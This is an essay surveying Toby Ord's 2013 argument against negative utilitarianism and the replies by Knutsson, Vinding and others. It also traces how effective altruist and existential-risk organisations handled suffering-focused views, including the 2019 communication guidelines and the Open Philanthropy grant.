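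In a short video on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called Benthamite proposed a physical unit instead. One unit of happiness is the happiness of the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of elementary particles, and one unit of suffering is the suffering of the most miserable brain that could be built from the same number. A commenter replied that there might be a hundred thousand such scales, each implying a different exchange rate. Another asked how many particles to use, since the amount of possible happiness might not rise in proportion to their number. Benthamite granted that both were good objections. The proposal shows that ratios other than one to one are coherent, but it gives no reason to care about this unit more than any other.

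Some philosophers doubt that anyone can compare happiness and suffering without making a value judgement. Knutsson (2016), in *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?*, largely agrees. Suppose one person thinks that a suicidally depressed man is as far below neutral as a researcher who has just made the discovery of a lifetime is above it. Another thinks it would take a much greater happiness to match that depression, perhaps one that no human has ever felt. Both could say that equal amounts count equally and still disagree about how much happiness and suffering there is in each case. In that case, nobody can state either the asymmetry or the symmetry between happiness and suffering in terms of weights.

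So classical utilitarians face the same problem of scale. Their answer is simpler, because once they know how feelings contribute to wellbeing, they only need to add up the wellbeing. But they still have to say how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering in one person's life, and Ord's argument doesn't settle this. Someone could think that a minute of torture lowers a person's wellbeing more than a year of joy raises it, and still be a classical utilitarian in his sense.

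### Five units of suffering for ten of happiness

Ord's worse-for-everyone argument measures happiness and suffering by how much each affects a person's wellbeing. Suppose a trade brings someone happiness H and suffering S. Their wellbeing changes by H − S, but a weak negative utilitarian who gives suffering k times the weight of happiness scores the trade at H − kS.

Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, which would leave each person 5 units better off. At k = 10, the trade's moral value is 10 − 50 = −40, so the weak negative utilitarian must call it wrong and say that people ought to prevent it. The same holds whenever k is greater than 2. For any k above 1, some trade benefits everyone but has negative moral value. At k = 1.5, for example, accepting 5 units of suffering for 6 of happiness leaves each person 1 unit better off, but its moral value is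 6 − 7.5 = −1.5.

Absolute negative utilitarians give happiness no weight, and lexical ones use it only to break ties, so both must reject every trade that adds suffering to gain happiness. Threshold negative utilitarians must reject such a trade when the suffering passes the threshold. Ord sees ways to avoid these results, but dislikes them. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians could say that happiness also adds nothing to a person's wellbeing, or only breaks ties there, which he calls "a crazy view about what is good for someone". Threshold negative utilitarians could count happiness and suffering equally below the threshold, but he thinks this would create an especially odd discontinuity and wouldn't satisfy the intuitions behind the view.

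Cases where everyone loses at once may be rare, but Ord thinks smaller ones are common. A weak negative utilitarian must sometimes say it is immoral for a very hungry person to stay for the end of a film, even if staying is better for that person. Other things being equal, people would also have to stop their friends and family from making such choices. Vinding replies that in practice such interference would do far more harm than good. That is probably true, but on the weak negative utilitarian view the filmgoer would still be doing something wrong by staying.

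Tännsjö (2015), in *Utilitarianism or Prioritarianism?*, uses a similar example to argue against prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. A patient will die at once without treatment, but can live one more year with a painful therapy. The year is worth +100 to the patient, but −1 morally once the bad moments are given extra weight. (A year with 200 units of happiness and 100 of suffering would give these totals at k = 2.01.) Tännsjö thinks it is obvious that the patient should be saved.

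Contrary to Ord's claim, the argument doesn't work against "all forms" of negative utilitarianism. Bruno Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, accepts that it works against the weak version, but points out that someone could give suffering extra weight only when comparing different people. On what Gustafsson calls Weak Lifetime Negative Utilitarianism, happiness and suffering count equally within each life, but lives that are bad overall count for more than lives that are good overall. If everyone accepts 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness, every life improves by 5 units, so the total must go up. If a life rises from −20 to −15 and bad lives have ten times the weight, the improvement counts for 50.

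A milder conflict returns when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a million people can each swap a life worth 0 for an even chance of a life worth +10 or one worth −6. The average result is +2, so each of them might sensibly accept. If bad lives count double, the average moral value is (10 − 12) ÷ 2 = −1, so a defender of the lifetime view must object. Refusing the gamble would not be worse for everyone, though, because about half of these people would end up worse off by accepting it.

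The lifetime view has a different problem, which is that it gives no special weight to an hour of agony in a happy life, although many negative utilitarians care most about agony. Tännsjö rejects whole-life prioritarianism for a related reason. It could favour treating one person's slight headache over another's intense pain if the person with the headache had the worse life overall.

### Whether suffering is also worse for the person

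Building the extra weight into the measure of wellbeing also avoids the conflict. On this view, a pain is worse for a person than an equally intense pleasure is good. Knutsson describes the view, and Mathison defends a version of it. Suppose H and S now measure intensity, and suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, both for the person and morally. Accepting 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness then leaves the person 40 units worse off, so rejecting the trade harms nobody. Accepting 5 to gain 60 leaves the person 10 units better off and is also morally good.

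Whether this is still negative utilitarianism depends on whether the scale measures intensity or wellbeing. The view counts suffering ten times as much as equally intense happiness, but it counts every unit of wellbeing the same, so on the wellbeing scale it is classical utilitarianism with a pessimistic theory of what is good for people. Knutsson distinguishes two steps, from feelings to wellbeing and from wellbeing to the value of the world, and Ord's argument only counts against adding weight at the second. A weak negative utilitarian could therefore accept the argument, move the weight to the first step, and keep the same priorities.

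Defenders of this view must say that people who gladly accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness are wrong about their own good. Tännsjö objects to a similar move by prioritarians because they would have to invent their own notion of prudence. He says a prudent person, as ordinarily understood, tries to get as much happiness as possible over a lifetime. He admits that this linguistic point is not a very strong argument.

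Vinding reverses Ord's example. Suppose everyone would refuse 5 units of intense suffering, even in exchange for 10 units of equally intense pleasure. A classical utilitarian who counts equal intensities equally must say that these people, too, are wrong about their own good, and that in theory they ought to undergo the suffering anyway. Any fixed exchange rate between intensities will conflict with somebody's preferences. One could avoid this by letting each person's considered preferences set the rate within their own life. But Ord's objection would then apply again, because giving suffering extra moral weight on top of that rate would mean condemning trades that are good for people by their own standards.

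Knutsson's other reply is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* individuals. On this view, there are processes in people's brains and moral judgements about which of them to reduce or promote, but no separate value for the person, so nothing can be worse for everyone. Even if that is right, everyone in Ord's example still wants the trade, and a negative utilitarian must still explain why they shouldn't have it.

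### The gym, the theatre and a friend at home

Ord's everyday examples of trading suffering for happiness include going to the gym, working hard to buy nicer food, and sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time. Knutsson doubts that these activities involve that trade. A healthy person may never feel worse than neutral while running for a bus. Even if they do, someone who only wanted to minimise their own suffering would do most of these things anyway, because exercise prevents ill health, a good job spares people a worse one, and entertainment prevents boredom. Vinding adds that people who arrive late at the theatre feel embarrassed and regretful, and that some go partly because they are afraid of missing out or looking like philistines.

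Knutsson gives a cleaner example, in which someone lets a medical company make them briefly ill for a fee, then spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. If some negative utilitarians have to call this imprudent, he finds that judgment reasonable.

Ozy Brennan, in *Toby Ord's Main Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism Is Correct*, thinks Vinding's explanation captures exactly what is wrong with the view. Brennan imagines a friend about to spend a quiet, pleasant evening at home, unaware of a play she would love. If all that matters is averting suffering, it would be wrong to tell her, because she might have to sprint to get there. On this view, a person who loves fine wine but wouldn't miss it has no reason to go on a tasting tour, while someone who can't tell fine wine from ordinary wine but worries about other people's judgement does. Books and music would no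 longer matter for someone so serene that they are rarely bored.

Brennan also objects to the motives that Vinding emphasises. Brennan calls the desire for status "a nasty, vicious little passion" and tries not to act on it, but endorses the desire for beauty, achievement and even physical pleasure. On Vinding's account, the desire for status is a reason to go to the theatre, but the desires Brennan endorses are not.

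Brennan's cases are better than Ord's because they remove the hidden benefits that Knutsson and Vinding rely on. Those two can fairly reply that real choices rarely exclude such benefits, so people's habits are poor evidence of how they weigh pure happiness against suffering. Vinding also notes that people often choose badly, as smokers do, and that Epicureans and many Buddhists would deny that such trades improve anyone's life. But a reader who thinks the friend would be better off at the play has to reject at least the strict versions of negative utilitarianism.

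A reader commenting on Brennan's essay replied that these cases are less of a threat to negative utilitarians who count frustrated preferences instead of suffering. If the friend likes great plays, keeping quiet frustrates her preference. The wine lover should take the tour if they want it more than the status seeker does. Brennan's art class example is harder, since someone happy with mediocre paintings may not want better taste until they acquire it. The reader doesn't find it strange that this person would gain nothing from the class, because giving people new preferences and then satisfying them is neutral on this view.

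This answer avoids Ord's argument, but it gives up most of the asymmetry because it treats gains and losses alike for preferences that people already have. If a group's preferences have a total strength of 100, and 70 of that is satisfied, then 30 is frustrated. As long as the preferences stay the same, minimising frustration is equivalent to maximising satisfaction. The two aims differ only when a choice creates or removes preferences, for example by creating new people.

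### Other explanations for the same intuitions

Ord ends his essay by asking what attracted people to negative utilitarianism, and suggests that other views explain the attraction better. He starts with Popper's contrast between a suffering person's appeal for help and the weaker case for making a contented man happier. This mixes the difference between suffering and happiness with the difference between being badly off and being well off. Ord separates them with a test case, and Vinding proposes a replacement:

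| Example | Prevent or relieve suffering for | Give happiness to |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | someone who is suffering | someone already doing well |
| Ord | a very happy, fortunate person facing minor suffering | someone whose life is wretched |
| Vinding | a very well-off person facing extreme suffering | people with wretched lives, through pleasures that relieve none of their suffering |

Anyone who would rather help the wretched person in Ord's case, or is less sure than before, was at least partly moved by concern for the worse off. Vinding objects that readers can hardly help imagining that a little happiness would ease the wretched person's suffering. His version removes this problem but replaces minor suffering with extreme suffering, so a preference for preventing it might only reflect how much is at stake. Neither case isolates the asymmetry between suffering and happiness. A case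 that did would need equal amounts of each, and both sides find it hard to define a common scale for measuring them.

Ord suggests that readers concerned for the worse off consider prioritarianism. He thinks it is flawed but much more plausible than negative utilitarianism. However, the case of Tännsjö's patient shows that prioritarians who apply the extra weight to moments face the same kind of objection as weak negative utilitarians. Applying it to whole lives avoids the objection, but Weak Lifetime Negative Utilitarianism avoids it too.

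Other people may be comparing relief for those who suffer now with the creation of new happy lives. Ord says their intuition may be about adding people, and points them to presentism, on which only people who exist now matter, and critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain level. Vinding thinks creating happy people might instead seem less urgent because suffering matters more than happiness. Ord gives no reason to prefer his explanation to this one.

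Ord has a better argument, which concerns utopias that someone could build only by forcing innocent people to suffer. Building one seems abhorrent, and Ord notes that it would still seem wrong if the utopia contained less suffering overall than the alternative. A negative utilitarian can't explain that, since the forced suffering would reduce the total, but someone who thinks it is wrong to use people in this way can. Vinding replies that causing suffering to prevent worse suffering often seems justified, while causing it to create pleasure doesn't. Both observations seem right, so the example may draw on two separate intuitions.

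Many people also think they have a duty to prevent suffering but none to create happiness. Ord says non-consequentialists can explain this by treating the creation of happiness as good but beyond the call of duty. He argues that negative utilitarians can't just drop the duty to create happiness, because a consequentialist who gives happiness no value must also see nothing wrong with destroying it. Vinding cites Clark Wolf's view that happiness is good in itself and destroying it is a problem, but nobody has a duty to create it. Wolf's view is a counterexample to Ord's claim that dropping this duty means giving happiness no moral value, but it avoids that result by giving up the rule that people must always bring about the best outcome.

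Ord repeatedly says that philosophers support these alternatives far more than negative utilitarianism, which, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported. Knutsson lists several who came close, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who called themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family". Knutsson also notes that James Griffin, who was sceptical of the asymmetry, believed that Popper's remarks about it "answered for the majority". Philosophers who reject utilitarianism may still accept the asymmetry, which is the only part of negative utilitarianism that Ord sets out to refute.

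Ord's last suggestion is to stay a classical utilitarian and focus on suffering for practical reasons. He distinguishes two positions of this kind:

- **Strong practically-negative utilitarianism** adds to the classical theory a belief about the facts: most people's lives, or even everyone's, hold more suffering than happiness.
- **Weak practically-negative utilitarianism** adds only the belief that relieving suffering often does more good than promoting happiness.

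Ord rejects the strong position because he thinks it implies that the average human life is bad, and so that a murder would be good, other things being equal. Vinding points out that the average life can be good even if most lives are bad. If 99 lives are worth −1 each and one is worth +200, the average is about +1. Vinding also finds it strange to define the position by human lives alone. Someone might think that most people's lives are good and still focus almost entirely on suffering, because animals fare so badly or because misery is easier to reduce than happiness is to increase.

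Ord thinks the weak position best accounts for negative utilitarian intuitions, and he expects almost all classical utilitarians to agree with it. It explains why people who want to do good would usually treat a disease before trying to make healthy people happier. But it can't explain why someone would still put suffering first when promoting happiness was just as effective, which is where classical and weak negative utilitarians disagree.

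On that case, Ord argues only against his opponents and never directly for equal weights. Mathison quotes G. E. Moore's 1903 warning that ethics would be much simpler if pain were exactly as great an evil as pleasure is a good, but that "we have no reason whatever to assume" it. The worse-for-everyone argument gives a reason to respect trades that are good for people within their own lives, but no reason to weigh one person's happy life equally against another person's miserable one. Someone can approve of every trade in Ord's examples and still think that it takes ten lives at +20 to make up for one life at −20.

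## How effective altruism and existential-risk organisations treated negative utilitarianism after 2013

Ord opens his essay by saying that he knows of no mainstream philosopher who ever supported negative utilitarianism and that philosophers treat the view as a "non-starter". Many of his readers had no training in philosophy, and these claims may have influenced them as much as his arguments did.

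### How many philosophers had supported the view

Knutsson replied with a list of counterexamples. He takes "mainstream philosopher" to mean roughly someone with a doctorate in philosophy or a career in it. These are his main cases:

| Philosopher | Position | Difference from strict negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| J. W. N. Watkins (1963) | Calls himself a "sort of negative utilitarian" | Also counts as bad some things that need not involve suffering |
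| Joseph Mendola (1990) | Improve the worst-off moment of experience in the world | Looks at the worst moment, not at total suffering |
| Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist (1995) | Suffering has more weight than happiness | Happiness still counts |
| Clark Wolf (1996) | Minimise suffering and deprivation | Covers only social and population choices |
| Thomas Metzinger (2003) | Minimise conscious suffering whenever possible | Offers this as common ground for people with other commitments |

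Whether these people refute Ord depends on what he meant by negative utilitarianism. He counts the weak version as a true form of it, and Arrhenius and Bykvist set out to find an acceptable theory of that kind, so by his own definition his claim was wrong. The list is much weaker evidence against him if he meant the strict version. Arrhenius and Bykvist endorse the world-destruction objection to that version, and nobody in the table clearly believes that the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering. Knutsson's clearest example of someone who does is Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who wrote in 2016, three years after Ord, that "only pain matters morally".

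Knutsson draws the same distinction. He thinks philosophers who use the name usually mean the strict version, and that it is less clear what they would say about the weak one. He also disputes Ord's remark that Buddhists do not appear to be consequentialists of any kind. Charles Goodman, an expert on Buddhist ethics, finds it "difficult to deny" that the Buddhist thinker Śāntideva was a consequentialist.

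In his critique on the Center for Reducing Suffering website, Vinding names other philosophers who defended the asymmetry itself, including Epicurus, Schopenhauer, W. D. Ross and Jamie Mayerfeld. If philosophers reject negative utilitarianism only because it is utilitarian, their rejection doesn't support Ord's case.

### Signs of the essay's influence

People have adopted Ord's classification more visibly than his conclusion. Mogensen took a label from it for a view he then defended with a new argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the topic page *Negative Utilitarianism* cites Ord for the difference between the absolute and lexical versions and for the threshold view, which falls between the lexical and weak versions. The page also lists his essay as further reading.

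Two editors had a small dispute over that reading list. Teo Ajantaival added Vinding's critique of Ord in 2022. An editor called Pablo replaced it with Vinding's reply to Gustafsson, arguing that the list already had Knutsson's detailed critique of Ord and needed more variety. Pablo invited anyone who disagreed to undo the change. Ajantaival put the critique back, calling Ord's essay "influential yet misleading". Neither editor proposed removing Ord's essay.

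Vinding judged in 2022 that the essay "seems to have been quite influential" and that people often cited it as making strong points against negative utilitarianism. He offers no figures, and he had a reason to think the essay mattered because he was writing a point-by-point reply to it. But the number of detailed responses is also evidence of its influence, since Knutsson, Contestabile and Vinding each answered it at length and Brennan defended it.

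None of this shows how many readers gave up negative utilitarianism, as Ord wanted them to. One forum commenter who was partial to the view disliked the essay because it didn't engage with good arguments for it, but found the essay "immensely helpful" for understanding what kind of utilitarian Ord was.

Ord and his colleagues also had influence that did not come from the essay but is easily credited to it. In 2019 Ord was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, and a member of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Nick Bostrom directed. Knutsson (2019), in a long complaint about how people in these circles behave, discusses a syllabus that the Centre compiled for university teachers. Its section on the far future listed seven texts, three of them by trustees of the Centre, and left out pessimists such as David Benatar and Christoph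 Fehige. Ord's entry was a piece on when to work on existential risk, not the 2013 essay, so if the section turned students away from suffering-focused views, the essay was not the reason.

### Extinction and astronomical suffering

Classical and negative utilitarians can work together on malaria or factory farming without settling their differences, but they find it harder to agree about the distant future. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued in his doctoral thesis that if humanity may survive for millions of years or more, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. That makes preventing extinction look overwhelmingly important. People who prioritise suffering worry more about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Some s-risks are also existential risks, but extinction can happen without suffering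 on that scale.

Lukas Gloor writes in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that for people whose main aim is to prevent bad outcomes, reducing s-risks comes before preventing extinction.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the weights given to happiness and suffering. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a good future with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and a 1% chance of a terrible one with 5,000 units of suffering and no happiness. Extinction scores zero. One project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Another shifts 0.1 percentage points of probability from the terrible future to the good one.

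| Project | Equal weights | Suffering counts triple | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less chance of extinction | +9.3 | +8.1 | −0.6 |
| Less chance of the terrible future | +6.0 | +16.0 | +5.0 |

A classical utilitarian would first fund the project to prevent extinction. Someone who gives suffering triple weight would want both projects to succeed but would first fund the one to prevent a terrible future. Only someone who gives happiness no weight would want the extinction project to fail. The order also depends on the probabilities. If the terrible future had a 7% chance instead of 1%, a classical utilitarian would also fund the project to prevent it first.

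Knutsson recalls that Gloor and the philosopher William MacAskill once discussed a compromise in which effective altruists would count suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. That would have made the movement's shared view a weak negative utilitarianism by Ord's definition. Knutsson isn't sure of the details and doesn't know whether the two agreed on anything.

### The guidelines of 2019

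In 2019, members of the two camps reached an understanding about how to write, though not about what to believe. It took the form of two documents, neither originally meant for publication.

In *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) asks people who write about existential risk and longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, to pay more attention to the concerns of people with suffering-focused views. He says writers should acknowledge that the future might contain "significant tragedy/suffering" even if humanity avoids early extinction, and shouldn't suggest that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. They should also point out assumptions that people with suffering-focused views might reject, such as the high value of many flourishing future generations. He asks anyone writing a foundational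 work to consider getting comments from someone familiar with s-risks.

If cooperation and the truth conflict, Beckstead wants writers to choose the truth, and not to treat an idea as more plausible than they think it is or cite work that doesn't deserve it. He also draws "a bright line" around severe and straightforward violations of ordinary morality that involve violence, such as robbing a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause. He says that people who commit or advocate such violations are not welcome in the movement.

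Ord endorsed this document, as did Bostrom, MacAskill, the researcher Carl Shulman and five organisations, including Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He thereby supported telling readers that some people reject the assumption that future happiness has value, a point he had hardly acknowledged in 2013. Endorsing the document didn't mean withdrawing any of his arguments. Beckstead doesn't mention the 2013 essay, but he recommends Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015), on how people with different values can gain by cooperating.

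The companion document came from the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity concerned mainly with s-risks. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, worry about readers who combine three beliefs:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- One should always do what seems best by one's own lights, whatever common sense and everyone else says.
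- One should take one's explicit beliefs literally and act on them, however unconventional the result.

Someone with all three beliefs is close to R. N. Smart's benevolent world-exploder, and Vollmer and colleagues treat him as a practical danger instead of a thought experiment. They think an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and so add to suffering. It would also violate people's rights and ruin the reputation of everyone who works on reducing suffering. They discourage acting alone and advocate pessimism about the future less, but they don't discourage taking ideas seriously because it is too central to effective altruism.

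Vollmer and colleagues recommend writing about ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They advise people who still want to discuss fundamental questions to go "beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against their own position. The advice covers scholarly publications as well as blogs and talks. Like Beckstead, they put honesty before cooperation. They also report that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive.

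For opposing arguments about value, they suggest Beckstead's thesis, an article by Theron Pummer and a short piece by Shulman, but not Ord's essay. This is some evidence against giving the essay a large role, because they knew the debate well and were listing the best cases against their own view.

A forum commenter thought the exchange was unequal because classical utilitarians had agreed to mention terrible futures, which they already had reason to fear, while the other side had agreed to present the case against its own values. The Foundation replied that both documents recommend moral uncertainty and fair treatment of other people's concerns, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism anyway. The commenter has a point, since Beckstead doesn't ask anyone to withhold a thesis about the future. But he does ask his readers to flag the assumption that suffering-focused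 critics dispute, so his side concedes something too.

### The grant

In July 2019, the same month the Foundation showed Knutsson both documents, Open Philanthropy awarded the Foundation $1,000,000 over two years. Beckstead was one of the two grant investigators. On its grant page, Open Philanthropy says it shares the aim of preventing suffering but has "felt ambivalent" about the Foundation's work. It considers such work speculative and potentially counterproductive unless people communicate about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the Foundation and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

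Knutsson alleges that the grant and the guidelines were connected, and asks whether the money served partly to silence pessimistic views. He had worked for the Foundation's research arm and left its website over the affair. He gathered from a conversation with one of the Foundation's managers that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says somebody told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

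Knutsson's other allegations concern his own work. Stefan Torges, the Foundation's co-director, asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction objection, which a journal had already accepted. Jonas Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged a forum post about the paper if the post's author had framed it in terms of destroying the world. Knutsson says he doesn't mean to ascribe malice to anyone at the Foundation. He is more suspicious of Beckstead and speculates, without giving direct evidence, that Beckstead exaggerated the danger of violence to suppress competing views.

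Knutsson says that when he put his questions to Open Philanthropy, it twice told him it had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges said he couldn't share further information, and later said the Foundation wasn't interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead in January 2020 and had seen no reply by the end of that month.

The Foundation explained itself publicly in December 2019, when it released both documents. It said it had worked with Beckstead on the guidelines to bring people concerned with s-risks and people concerned with existential risks closer together. It expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. It also admitted it should have asked for comments more systematically and published the documents sooner.

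The Foundation itself connected the guidelines with the grant, and Open Philanthropy's aims for the grant were close to what the guidelines recommend. No one has shown that the money was conditional on the guidelines. A funder may reasonably prefer a grantee that takes care not to inspire violence. The problem is that the advice also reached university researchers, some of whom might hope for grants, and that they couldn't cite it publicly until December.

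Most effective altruists who discussed Knutsson's complaint in the forum thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* had little sympathy for it. Peter Hurford thought it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world, and criticised Knutsson for not giving the people he accused a chance to respond. Knutsson had also called Ord's essay one-sided and misleading, partly because it uses the world-destruction objection without mentioning the replacement argument against classical utilitarianism. A commenter replied that academic standards didn't apply because Ord's website listed the essay as an "unpolished idea". This defence is weak because the essay opens by appealing to what academic philosophers think.

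### The movement since 2019

The Foundation's research arm became the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose website lists "The case for suffering-focused ethics" among its fundamental texts. The organisation has therefore kept its moral starting point public, despite its caution about pessimism.

Effective altruists have also argued about what people outside the movement believe. In a 2022 book on longtermism, MacAskill reported a survey in which people were as positive about creating a new happy person as they were negative about creating a new unhappy one. The forum essay *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* accepts this as a summary of one question, but argues that other answers in the same survey were far from symmetric. On average, respondents thought that a life or a population needed considerably more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile, even when told that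 the two were equally intense. Ord would have asked what "equally intense" meant to them. The survey covers people in general, so it doesn't show how common these views are among effective altruists.

In March 2025 the forum held an Existential Choices Debate Week on whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. A forum user, JoA (2025), contributed a link to Knutsson's article *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* in a post of the same name. The article had appeared a week earlier in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Knutsson argues, without assuming a particular moral theory, that people should weigh risks against one another, because a measure that reduces one may increase another and money spent on one isn't available for the rest.

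In the passage JoA quotes, Knutsson concludes that people should pursue measures against extinction only if these also reduce, or at least don't increase, s-risks and what he calls personal disasters. JoA took this to mean that Knutsson sides with improving the future.

Taken strictly, this condition is very demanding. Preventing a deadly pandemic would spare many people a personal disaster, but if it also saved humanity from extinction, every terrible future that depends on humanity's survival would remain possible. In the example with invented figures, the project to prevent extinction fails Knutsson's test, although someone who gives suffering triple weight would support it. Work to improve the futures in which humanity survives meets the condition much more easily. Beckstead's list of such work includes preventing arms races in artificial intelligence and building a more inclusive and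 reflective culture, and people on both sides of Ord's argument could support either.
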